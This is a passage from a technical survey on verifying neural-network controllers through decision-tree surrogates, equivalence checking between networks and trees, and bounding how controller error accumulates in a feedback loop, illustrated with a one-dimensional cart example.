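The proof of equivalence uses induction over the layers, considering only the states that reach a given leaf. The algorithm's formulas for the first hidden layer are the network's own weighted sums, so they are correct. If the formulas for one layer are correct, the formulas for the next are too, because each unit's weighted sum is positive either for all states at the leaf or for none of them, so its output is either its formula or zero throughout the leaf. The final scores therefore agree. Every state reaches exactly one leaf,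 so the network and the tree choose the same action in every state if they break ties in the same way.

This theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, so it may still choose a different action from the tree where two scores are nearly equal.

### Speed-ups on two small tasks

Chang and colleagues tried the conversion on two standard control tasks, MountainCar (the car in the valley) and CartPole (the cart with a pole). For MountainCar, they wanted to prove that the car reaches the goal within T steps when it starts at rest at any position between −0.11 and −0.10. For CartPole, they wanted to prove that the pole is within 12 degrees of upright at step T, with no limit on its angle before then, from a small range of starting positions and angles. Every conversion took less than a minute.

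The first experiments used bounded model checking, which encodes all T steps in one formula. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit, whose equivalent tree has three leaves, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) to check more than 38 steps with the network or more than 64 with the tree. In CartPole, it could not check more than ten steps within that time with either networks or trees.

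Chang and colleagues then computed the reachable states one or two steps at a time and enclosed them in a rectangle after each stage, which gives looser sets but much shorter formulas. This way, verification was up to 21 times as fast with the tree as with the network over 200 steps of MountainCar, and up to twice as fast over 25 steps of CartPole. All these times come from a solver that the team built on Z3 and the optimiser Gurobi. They leave fuller comparisons with leading verification tools to future work, so the results do not show whether conversion beats the best direct methods.

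The drop from 21 to 2 probably has more than one cause. The gain increased with the number of layers, and the CartPole networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of eight units. The MountainCar networks included one with two layers of 32. Conversion also doesn't simplify the plant, and the equations for CartPole contain sines, cosines, products and squared velocities, whereas those for MountainCar contain a single cosine. If a solver spends half its time on the plant, eliminating all the time spent on the controller would only double the speed. Both versions of the CartPole controllers also failed beyond ten steps, which suggests that the plant was the main obstacle.

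The other likely cause is the number of inputs, four instead of two, which has a large effect on the size of the tree.

### How large an exact tree can get

In a network with two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the plane of states. Two lines cross at most once, so w lines cut the plane into at most 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2 parts, which is 529 for 32 units. Within each part, the 32 units of a second layer also switch along lines and cut it into at most 529 smaller parts. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units therefore has at most 529² = 279,841 linear pieces.

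Chang and colleagues use the general form of this bound. For n inputs, each hidden layer of width w contributes a factor

C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)

where C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the w units. The number of pieces is at most the product of these factors. The choice between K actions can split each piece further, into at most 2^(K − 1) leaves. Here is the bound on the pieces for four sizes of network, the last being that of the quadrotor controller in ARCH-COMP:

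| Inputs | Hidden layers | Conceivable patterns | Pieces, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 279,841 |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 65,536 | 26,569 |
| 4 | 32, 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 12 | 64, 64, 64 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | about 7 × 10³⁷ |

Chang and colleagues describe the size of the tree as polynomial in the width of the network. That is true for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, which is 4 in the first row and 36 in the last. For the larger of the two CartPole networks, in the second row, the bound allows 41% of the conceivable patterns to occur, so it guarantees much less pruning than for MountainCar. Chang and colleagues also observed that the trees grew faster for CartPole, which they attribute to its four inputs.

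These are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces, but it is hard to find out in advance. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP) even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one piece.

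They also found six different definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, and the number of regions in a network depends on which definition is used. One of their examples is a network with six hidden units that computes a function with three linear pieces. Of the 64 possible patterns of active and inactive units, seven occur, two of them only along a line. A tree that splits on whether each unit is active can have a separate leaf for each pattern, even though three formulas are enough to describe the function.

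*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share the neurons' parameters. The model grows during conversion because every branch is written out separately.

### What happens to readability

A person can still follow a single decision in an exact tree. In the tree that *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) constructs, a path has one test for each hidden unit and one for each pair of outputs, so 64 hidden units and three actions give 67 tests before any pruning. But each test uses a weighted sum of all the state variables, and nobody can understand the whole controller by reading a hundred thousand leaves.

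Approximate trees can already be too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees grow from 1,800 tests to about 4,200 when the maximum depth rises from 15 to 20. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses trees because their rules suit human reasoning, then prunes the distilled trees to make them easier to interpret. An exact tree allows little pruning. One can remove branches that no state reaches and merge leaves that hold the same action, but any cut that changes the action for even one state breaks the equivalence.

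The single-variable tests of an ordinary decision tree also cannot replace the weighted sums. Suppose a network pushes left when x₁ + x₂ > 0 and right otherwise. An ordinary tree divides the plane into finitely many boxes, so the border between its "left" and "right" regions consists of horizontal and vertical segments. Adding leaves can bring this border closer to the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 0 but can never make the two coincide. Exact trees therefore need oblique splits, which test a linear combination of several variables. VIPER uses single-variable splits, so for most networks no amount of training would make its trees exact.

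Oblique splits also make verification harder. They produce leaves with slanted sides instead of boxes, and a set of states that crosses a slanted side is harder to cut and enclose tightly. This problem does not arise in the one-dimensional cart example, because every linear test on a single variable is a threshold.

### Training a controller that is easy to convert

If the engineers can train a new controller, they can choose a design with only a few linear pieces. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, do this by dividing the state space into boxes before training. The first layer of their network replaces the state by the corners of the box that contains it. The remaining layers compute coefficients from those corners, and the action is

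u = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

All states in a box produce the same coefficients, so the network applies one linear controller per box. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train the network without modification. Running the network on a single state from each box and recording the coefficients gives the linear controllers. This extraction took less than 0.05 seconds. Tian and colleagues prove that the system follows exactly the same paths with the extracted controllers as with the network.

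In one example, the state has two variables between −2 and 2, and there are four boxes, each with its own formula. In the box where both variables are negative, the trained controller is approximately u = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂. The other three formulas are similar.

They verified 26 combinations of task and network size with Flow*, an established tool for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, and compared the results with two tools for ordinary networks:

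- Their own method succeeded in all 26 cases.
- Polar succeeded in 20 and took up to 54.8 times as long.
- Verisig 2.0, which does not handle ReLU networks, succeeded in nine. It took up to 438.6 times as long on one processor core, and up to 58.1 times as long on 20 cores.

Both ratios for Verisig 2.0 come from a task whose networks had four hidden layers of 200 units. On that task, Tian and colleagues' method took 3.3 seconds, Polar took 157 seconds, and Verisig 2.0 took 24 minutes on one core. The size of the new network hardly affects its verification time, because the verifier processes only the extracted formulas. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the method computed 15 steps in under 18 minutes, while the other two tools timed out after two steps.

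These ratios compare different controllers trained for the same task, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. The method does not verify an existing network. In the main text, they report the number of boxes for four tasks as 1, 4, 16 and 1. The quadrotor is one of the two tasks with a single box, so its verified controller is one linear formula for each of three control signals, valid over the whole state space. The result is useful, but it mainly suggests that this task did not need a neural network's flexibility at run time. Harder tasks would need more boxes, and halving the range of each of 12 variables already gives 4,096 boxes.

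The boxes also make the controller discontinuous, because the action can jump where two of them meet. In the example with four boxes, the jump is at most 0.24, where x₁ crosses zero. To check whether such jumps make the system fragile, Tian and colleagues added random noise to the observed state. Rewards fell about as much as with ordinary networks.

### Approximating and listing the exceptions

A small, inexact surrogate for an existing network becomes exactly equivalent to it when combined with a list of every state where the two differ.

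Suppose the cart's position sensor reports positions from −1.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. The controller can receive only 201 readings, so a program can try them all. The network with the spike agrees with −0.5x on every reading except 0.91, where it outputs 0.5. The exact model is therefore u = 0.5 if the reading is 0.91 and u = −0.5x otherwise, and a verifier that uses this model finds the crash.

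Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, use this idea in the opposite direction. They start with a controller stored as a table that lists the control inputs that provably achieve the goal from each cell of a grid. To fit this controller into the small memory of an embedded chip, they train a network on the entire table, then run it on every state in the table. Wherever the network's choice is not among the listed inputs, they store a correct one separately. The combined controller succeeds from the same starting states as the table. The network only has to choose one of the valid inputs, rather than reproduce a particular one.

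The network was wrong on between 0.002% and 3.6% of the states. For a car model with five state variables, it took 1.5 megabytes, compared with 47 gigabytes for the original table. The 1.5 megabytes appears to cover only the network. The exceptions were 0.45% of the states, and storing them would take about 200 megabytes more if each used as much space as the average state in the original table, or less if the chip stores a single valid input for each.

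Majumdar and colleagues also compress the plant's table of possible next states and compare two ways of correcting the network's errors. The first finds the network's largest error over the whole table and widens every prediction by that amount. The second keeps the wrong predictions in a list. With widening, the networks take only 488 kilobytes, but the predictions include, on average, 59% more transitions than the plant has. With the list, the excess is 3%, but the networks take 13 to 33 megabytes.

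Both corrections depend on checking every entry, so the domain has to be finite and small enough to enumerate. The car's table had 1.7 billion pairs of states and inputs, which a cluster could handle. Six sensors with 201 possible readings each would give 66 trillion combinations. If the state is a real number, no program can try every value, and a list of exceptions found by sampling could miss disagreements at untested states, just as a sampled measure of fidelity can.

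### Controllers with memory

The networks above choose each action from the current state alone, so a model that matches the network on every state also matches it over any number of steps. A recurrent network also carries an internal state from one step to the next, so a small difference between its internal state and the model's may have no effect at first but change an action much later.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. They perform computations such as long addition and do not control a physical plant. The networks are trained on an expert's observations and actions, but not on the expert's internal state. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers without error in the tests.

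Papazov and colleagues do not treat this as proof. They show that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute an input length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. They also construct controllers that reproduce every expert run within the training lengths but stop too early on longer inputs.

Some methods extract a finite-state machine from the network, which is a controller with a finite list of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. One method groups internal states of the network that lie close together, then merges groups until each input symbol leads from each group to a single next group. Another applies to networks whose weights are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It trains the network further to push these probabilities towards 0 or 1, then keeps the most probable move.

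Eight proofs show that extracted machines match the expert's algorithm on inputs of every length. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program checked the finite parts. A separate theorem extends the results from the extracted machines to the trained networks, but only under an assumption that depends on the extraction method.

The grouping method relies on the assumption that no further run of the network would change the extracted machine. The evidence for this is that in one experiment the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.

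For the method with probabilities, the network's internal state must stay within a distance ε of the machine's state, for all valid inputs and all run lengths. The scores must also satisfy

μ > ε + 2ρ

Here μ is the smallest margin by which the correct action outscores any other when the internal state is exact, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. A shift of ε in the internal state can reduce this margin by at most ε, and rounding can change each of the two scores by up to ρ. If the inequality holds, the correct action still has the highest score at every step.

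The condition on μ is easy to check because μ depends on a finite set of transitions. The bound on ε is harder to check because it has to hold for runs of any length. In the experiments, the probabilities of the second most likely moves fell towards 10⁻⁷. If that much weight moved to a wrong state at each step and never returned, only 37% would remain on the right state after ten million steps. Some of the trained controllers ran correctly for 50 million steps in tests, so errors evidently do not accumulate this way on those inputs. Longer training made the probabilities far smaller, though never exactly zero. Papazov and colleagues support the bound for unlimited runs with experiments instead of a proof.

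## Proving that two controllers agree

An exact tree agrees with its network by construction, but most surrogates, including VIPER's trees, are trained on samples. Someone then has to prove how much the surrogate and the network can differ. Tools called equivalence checkers search for such a proof. Researchers built them mainly to compare a network with a compressed copy of itself, and their best technique helps little with a tree. But a tree can be checked more simply, one leaf at a time.

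### Close scores and equal choices

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, work with two established definitions of agreement. Two controllers f and g are ε-equivalent on a domain if

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every state x in the domain

For controllers with several outputs, the bars can stand for the largest difference across the outputs. ε-equivalence is another name for the uniform error bound, and it suits controllers whose output is the action itself, such as a thrust.

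Top-1 equivalence suits controllers that score a list of actions and take the best. It requires that, in each state, both controllers give the highest score to the same action, which for such controllers is exact equivalence.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose that the cart can only move 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right, and that the two controllers give these scores at x = 0.7:

| | Score for left | Score for right | Next position |
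|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Surrogate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.2 |

The surrogate's scores differ from the network's by at most 0.02, but the network keeps the cart on the track and the surrogate drives it off. Conversely, multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes them greatly but never changes which action it selects.

A small ε guarantees the same choice in states where the network scores one action well above the others. If every score changes by less than ε, the top action's lead shrinks by less than 2ε, so a lead of at least 2ε is enough. At x = 0.7 the network's lead is only 0.01, so the guarantee applies there only if ε is at most 0.005.

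### Why a proof can be hard to find

Checking ε-equivalence is at least as hard as verifying a network on its own, because any query about whether a network's output stays inside an interval can be written as an ε-equivalence check. The surrogate always outputs the interval's midpoint, and ε is half the interval's width. For example, if the surrogate outputs the action 0 in every state and ε = 0.6, ε-equivalence means that the cart's network always outputs a value between −0.6 and 0.6, which is an ordinary open-loop query.

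One-sided queries can also be written as ε-equivalence problems. To check whether the output is always below 0.4, we can compute a crude lower bound, say −2, and use the interval from −2 to 0.4. The query then becomes whether the network is ε-equivalent to the constant −0.8, with ε = 1.2. A fast method for every ε-equivalence problem would therefore also answer all these queries quickly, which no known method does.

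*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. Being in coNP means that every "no" answer has a short certificate, which here is a list of the units active in each network at some state where the two outputs differ by more than ε. With that list fixed, both networks are linear, and linear programming quickly finds such a state. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in coNP.

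The 2024 paper proves the same for top-1 equivalence. The proof starts with a network and a list of strict linear conditions on its input and output, and asks whether any state satisfies them all. From these it builds two controllers with two actions each:

- One controller has the scores y + 1 and y − 1, where y is an output of the original network. It always chooses action 1.
- The other has the scores d and −d, where d is positive if some condition fails and negative if all of them hold with room to spare. It chooses action 2 exactly where all the conditions hold.

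The two controllers are top-1 equivalent exactly when no state satisfies the conditions, so an equivalence checker could solve any verification problem of this form.

These are worst-case results, and particular pairs can be easy to check. For example, two identical copies of a network are trivially equivalent, however large they are.

### Three ways to compare two networks

In 2020, Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz expressed the comparison as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program encodes both networks with the same input variables and maximises the difference between their outputs. If the maximum is below ε, the networks are ε-equivalent.

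In a standard encoding, each ReLU unit has a variable a that equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If the unit's weighted sum z can lie between −3 and 2, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2a, y ≤ z + 3(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The two networks can have completely different structures, but every undecided unit in either one adds another yes-or-no choice. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2021 that the method worked well on small instances, such as two digit-recognition networks with 84 ReLU units in total.

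Geometric path enumeration pushes a whole set of inputs through the first network and cuts the set wherever a unit switches, so that the network is linear on each piece. It then sends each piece of the input set through the second network, cutting further where needed. Both networks are linear on every resulting piece, and linear programming finds the largest difference between their outputs.

The cart's network with the spike has five pieces, and the surrogate −0.5x adds no cuts. Between x = 0.901 and x = 0.919, the difference between the two controllers is 0.5 + 0.5x, which reaches 0.9595 at x = 0.919. The difference is zero on the two outer pieces and at most 0.9595 on the two steep sides of the spike. The controllers are therefore ε-equivalent only for ε above 0.9595.

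Exact enumeration took about 15 hours in total on the nine pairs of networks in the 2021 experiments. Teuber and colleagues reduced this to 26 minutes by approximating some units and cutting only when the approximation was too loose to prove equivalence. The algorithm still has to estimate how many cuts each piece will need, and their best rule tries one fewer than the previous piece needed. If the algorithm had been given the right number in advance, the total time would have been under 11 minutes.

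The third method, differential verification, bounds the difference between two networks layer by layer. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of corresponding layers, and let W₁, b₁ and W₂, b₂ be the weights and constants of the next layer in each network. The next weighted sums differ by

W₁(y₁ − y₂) + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

The difference between the two controllers' outputs at each layer comes from the difference carried over from earlier layers and the difference between the layers' parameters. If both are small, the output difference is small too, even when the outputs themselves range widely.

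For example, two networks with one unit each might output ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.99x) for x between −1 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives [0, 1] and [0, 0.99], and subtracting these intervals shows only that the outputs differ by at most 1. The differential method starts from the weighted sums, which differ by at most 0.01. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01, a bound 100 times tighter.

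### Where difference bounds help

Teuber and colleagues' 2024 tool, VeryDiff, represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point and a list of directions in which one can move by limited amounts, so it records how the outputs depend on the inputs. VeryDiff propagates a zonotope for each network and one for their difference. Each unit is always active, always inactive or undecided on the current region, which gives nine cases for a pair of units. In six of them, the difference after the ReLU is linear. In the other three, VeryDiff computes a set that encloses it. If the final bound is too loose, the tool halves the input region and repeats the analysis.

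The main tests compared networks with pruned versions of themselves, from which some units had been removed. One set used controllers from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with five inputs, layers of 50 units and ε = 0.05. The other used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, two layers of 100 units and ε = 1. Each tool had two minutes per query on a single processor thread. These are the numbers of equivalence proofs:

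| Tool | ACAS Xu, 306 queries | Digits, 701 queries |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| VeryDiff without difference bounds | 149 | 23 |
| α,β-CROWN, a general verifier | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou, a general verifier | 110 | 10 |
| Path enumeration | 37 | 0 |
| Mixed-integer program | 16 | 7 of the first 400 |

VeryDiff also found counterexamples for 153 of the ACAS Xu queries, leaving three unsolved. On the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, though running on a single thread put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it normally uses graphics processors.

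The second row matters most for controllers. The difference bounds helped enormously with the digits, but for ACAS Xu they added only one proof and slightly slowed the typical query. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and repeatedly halving the input region seems to work just as well there. Many controllers have few inputs, so the gains on image networks probably overstate how much differential verification would help them.

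The method also depends on the two networks having similar weights. ReluDiff, an earlier differential tool, quickly verified ACAS Xu networks whose weights had lost some digits, a mean change of about 0.00009. On retrained versions, whose weights had a mean change of 0.48, it was much slower than path enumeration and timed out for small ε. In Teuber and colleagues' 2024 tests on rice-classification networks, difference bounds typically made VeryDiff more than 100 times as fast when the weights differed by less than 20 in total, and the speedup shrank as the total difference grew.

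A tree has no layers or units that correspond to the network's. Its action is constant within each leaf, so one can write it there as a network whose weights are all zero. But with W₂ = 0, the formula above simplifies to W₁y₁ + b₁ − b₂, which is the network's weighted sum minus a constant, so bounding the difference is the same task as bounding the network.

Two tools from 2026 extend these techniques, but for a single network run on two nearby inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, built on VeryDiff to prove that small perturbations do not change a network's confident choices. They handled networks with 500 ReLU units, while the earlier method they compared against scaled to 15. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split a problem according to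 which of the two runs gives a unit the larger value. On 817 problems, some with ACAS Xu, this solved more instances than splitting on whether single units are active. Both tools rely on pairing each unit with itself across the two runs, and a network and a tree have no such pairing.

Teuber and colleagues point out that none of the equivalence checkers available in 2024 came with a principled argument that its proofs remain valid despite floating-point errors. In 2021, they saw a linear-programming solver return drastically different maxima for the same problem, so they rechecked with exact arithmetic before discarding a case.

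### Agreement where the network is confident

Difference bounds do not help with top-1 equivalence. Suppose a tool has proved that all scores differ by less than 0.02. In states where the network prefers left by a tiny margin, the surrogate's score for left might still be almost 0.04 below its score for right, so the bound does not rule out the surrogate choosing right. In the experiments, difference bounds reduced the number of top-1 proofs from 895 to 885 on one set of digit networks, because computing them took time.

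A minimum lead solves this problem, and Teuber and colleagues express it as a confidence. Many classifiers turn their scores into percentages with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Two networks are δ-top-1 equivalent if they make the same choice wherever the original network's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of δ implies that the winning score leads every other score by at least

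ln(δ/(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so by the 2ε rule, a surrogate whose scores are all within 1.09 of the network's must make the same choice.

The test for this property used small networks that classify particle collisions at CERN. They had 16 inputs, five classes, and either two hidden layers of 20 to 80 units or four of 20. Given ten minutes per query, VeryDiff produced 77 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 18. On the queries both proved, VeryDiff was typically 324 times as fast. But 1,427 of the 1,600 queries had a counterexample, so the pruned networks usually did not agree with the originals on the regions tested, even at these confidence levels.

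The states that δ-top-1 equivalence leaves out are a serious gap for a controller. The network's confidence is low near the border between two actions, and a cart that the controller keeps pushing back and forth may cross that border at every other step. A proof about the surrogate doesn't cover the network in those states unless the surrogate is set-valued and allows both actions there. If the network is never confident, δ-top-1 equivalence holds even if the network and the surrogate never choose the same action.

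### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Since an ordinary tree returns a single action on each leaf's box of states, proving that a network agrees with it takes one open-loop query per leaf:

- If the controllers choose from a list, is there a state in the box where another action scores higher than the leaf's action?
- If the output is the action itself, is there a state in the box where it differs from the leaf's action by ε or more?

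If the answer is "no" for every leaf, the network and the tree agree on the whole domain, or agree to within ε if the outputs are continuous. Any open-loop verifier can answer these queries, and different computers can work on different leaves. Each query is still NP-hard in the worst case, but a smaller box leaves fewer units undecided. On the left half of the track, for example, only the first of the cart network's five units is active, so the network's output is −0.5x.

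For example, a tree might cut the track into four equal intervals and return the actions 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. A network that outputs −0.5x everywhere varies by 0.25 on each interval, so it stays within 0.125 of that interval's action, and the check succeeds for any ε above 0.125. For the network with the spike, the check fails on the last leaf. The solver might return x = 0.91, where the network outputs 0.5 and the tree outputs −0.375.

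A tree whose leaves hold constant actions needs many leaves to follow a continuous output closely. For this cart, k equal leaves allow an ε just above 0.5/k, so reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 50 leaves, and the same resolution in six state variables would take 15.6 billion. A tree whose leaves hold linear formulas needs far fewer, and a single leaf is enough for −0.5x. The query is then whether the network's output stays within ε of the formula, which is no harder to state than the query for a constant.

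When the controllers choose from a list of actions, the tree and the network usually disagree somewhere, because most networks have slanted borders between their actions and a tree with single-variable tests cannot reproduce them. The query then returns a state near the border where they differ. One can split the leaf there, correct the action on one side and repeat the check, but some box will always straddle the border. The options are to use oblique splits, as an exact conversion does, or to stop at a minimum box size and let the surrogate return both actions in the remaining boxes.

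If the tree has an inductive invariant, the check only needs to show that the network and the tree agree on every state in that invariant. In each of these states, the network takes the tree's action, which leads to another state in the invariant. The network therefore never leaves the invariant, and the actions it would take elsewhere do not matter.

### When the proof is worth its cost

If the property is an open-loop query, an engineer might as well verify the network directly. Checking agreement is as hard as verifying a network, and a proof of agreement would take several open-loop queries to answer one.

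A direct proof of closed-loop safety has to follow the network and the plant together through every time step, and its overestimates accumulate. The leaf queries involve neither the plant nor time steps, and an overestimate on one leaf doesn't affect the others. If the tree and the network agree exactly, the closed-loop part of the proof can use the tree in place of the network. If they agree only to within ε, the proof must also show that the loop stays safe when the controller's output is off by up to ε at every step.

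Engineers can also reuse a proof of agreement. Suppose that it takes A hours, that verifying one property takes D hours with the network and T hours with the tree, and that there are k properties. Agreement is the cheaper route if

A + kT < kD

With A = 10, D = 2 and T = 0.1, the agreement proof saves computation overall from the sixth property onwards. The proof remains valid if engineers change the safety limits or the plant, as long as the states stay in the domain. Teuber and colleagues mentioned this kind of use in 2021, for cases where verifying a large network repeatedly would take too much computation.

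In Schilling and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, verifying the network directly took at least 2.7 hours in total, while verifying the tree took at most 6.5 minutes. A tree learned from 500 examples has at most 500 leaves. If we assume that a verifier needs ten seconds per leaf, checking that the tree and network agree would take at most about 83 minutes. Proving agreement and then verifying the tree would therefore be faster than verifying the network directly, even for a single property. But a tree trained on 500 examples almost certainly disagrees with its network somewhere, which would make a proof of agreement impossible. For small controllers, disagreement is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

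The approach makes little sense for a single property over a few steps, which a direct verification tool can often prove in seconds. It also fails when the network has so many inputs that an accurate tree would be enormous. And if engineers keep retraining the network, every new version needs a new proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes how to save some of this work for compressed networks by reusing the parts of the original network's proof that rule out violations. This reuse works better after quantization than after pruning. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits and mostly preserves which units are active.

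### Compressing a network under an equivalence check

Instead of checking a finished surrogate, one can make the check part of its construction. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, do this for quantization. Their method repeats two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by random variation and selection, looks for the smallest number of bits per layer. The quantized network must make the same choices as the original on a list of test inputs.
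2. A verifier searches for an input where the two choices differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the method returns to step 1. If none exists in the regions checked, the quantized network is final.

The method succeeded on five ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units each. It needed between 5 and 14 bits per layer and took only a few minutes. For two small digit networks, it took hours when only ten or fewer pixels could vary, and timed out when all 784 could. Every successful run needed just one round, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples lead to a better candidate. (Work on compression has since branched out into probabilistic certificates of similarity, the subject of *SimCert* (2026).)

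Matos and colleagues checked equivalence only in regions around one sample input per class, so the networks could still disagree elsewhere. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the check succeeded, but accuracy fell from 93% to 83% after quantization, which means the quantized network classified some flowers differently from the original.

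## Carrying a bounded error through the feedback loop

A uniform error bound ε limits how far the network's action can be from the surrogate's in any one state. In a feedback loop, a slightly different action leads to a different next state, and the differences can add up. A safety proof about the surrogate covers the network only if the proof allows for an error of up to ε at every step.

### The error as a disturbance

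Let e be the network's action minus the surrogate's action in the current state. The size of e never exceeds ε, so running the network is the same as running the surrogate with a disturbance of at most ε added to each action. Control theorists have many methods for proving that a loop is safe under every disturbance up to a given size. If one of these methods proves that the surrogate's loop is safe under every disturbance up to ε, then the network's loop is safe too, because the values of e are among those disturbances.

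For the cart with the surrogate u = −0.5x, the disturbed loop is

x' = 0.5x + e, with |e| ≤ ε

A cart within r of the middle moves to a position within 0.5r + ε of it. This bound is at most r exactly when r ≥ 2ε, and in that case a cart that starts in [−r, r] never leaves it. The whole track has r = 1, which allows ε up to 0.5. Any network that provably stays within 0.5 of −0.5x therefore keeps the cart on the track forever.

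A smaller ε also limits where the cart ends up. With ε = 0.05, the cart's distance from the middle shrinks towards 0.1 or less, but the cart may never reach the middle. For example, the network u = −0.5x + 0.05 brings it to rest at 0.1.

The network with the spike needs an ε of about 0.96, so the proof correctly fails. But it also fails for some safe networks. The controller u = −1.2x moves the cart from x to −0.2x, closer to the middle than the surrogate would. At the ends of the track, its action differs from the surrogate's by 0.7, which is more than 0.5. Because ε bounds the size of the difference but not its direction, the proof has to allow for an outward push of 0.7 at x = 1. This network never makes that push, so the resulting counterexample is spurious.

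The same argument works for the tree with four equal leaves and the actions 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375, which stays within 0.125 of a network that outputs −0.5x. On the leaf from 0.5 to 1, the tree moves the cart to between 0.125 and 0.625, and the disturbance widens this range to between 0 and 0.75. On the leaf from 0 to 0.5, the cart ends up between −0.25 and 0.5 with the disturbance included. The other two leaves are mirror images, so the cart stays on the track.

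The error bound must hold at every state the disturbed loop can reach. If the proof uses an inductive invariant, bounding the error inside the invariant is enough, as with exact agreement.

### How the error grows over time

Sometimes there is no invariant, and engineers know only that the surrogate's runs keep a certain distance from the unsafe states for T steps. They then need to know how far the network's run can drift from the surrogate's when both start in the same state.

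This depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the surrogate's loop, which is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. For u = −0.5x, L is 0.5. Suppose the two runs are a distance d apart. One step of the surrogate's loop turns this into at most L·d, and the difference between the controllers adds at most ε. (For the cart, changing the action by some amount changes the next state by the same amount. For other plants, ε has to be multiplied by the plant's sensitivity to the action.) The runs start together, so they are at most ε apart after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after T steps

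deviation ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

If L is below 1, the loop contracts and the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. If L is 1, the bound is Tε. If L is above 1, it grows geometrically. For ε = 0.01:

| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Limit for any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | none |
| 1.02 | 0.11 | 3.1 | none |
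| 1.5 | 1.1 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | none |

The cart shows both kinds of growth. The surrogate u = 0 leaves the cart where it is, so every start on the track is safe and L is 1. A network that always outputs 0.01 is very close to this surrogate, but under it a cart starting at 0.5 leaves the track at step 51. With u = −2.5x, L is 1.5. A cart at exactly 0 then stays there forever, but errors of 0.01 per step can drive it off the track in ten steps.

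Controllers that act frequently take many steps, so even a slightly unstable loop is a problem. Over the 500 steps of ARCH-COMP's pole-balancing task, an L of 1.02 would allow the deviation to reach about a million times ε.

The formula usually overestimates the distance, since it assumes that every step stretches it by the largest possible factor and that all the errors push in the same direction. It also requires a finite L, which a tree doesn't have. Under the four-leaf tree, two carts that start very close together on either side of 0.5 are 0.25 apart after one step. For trees, a better method is to compute the reachable sets with the disturbance included, as in the invariant proof above.

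### Approximate bisimulation

Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed approximate bisimulation, a theory of systems whose runs stay close to each other for all time. Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision δ if there is a way to pair their states such that:

- the outputs of paired states differ by at most δ
- whenever either system makes a move from a paired state, the other has a move that leads to another pair.

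Every run of one system then has a matching run of the other that stays within δ of it. With δ = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation, in which the two systems behave identically.

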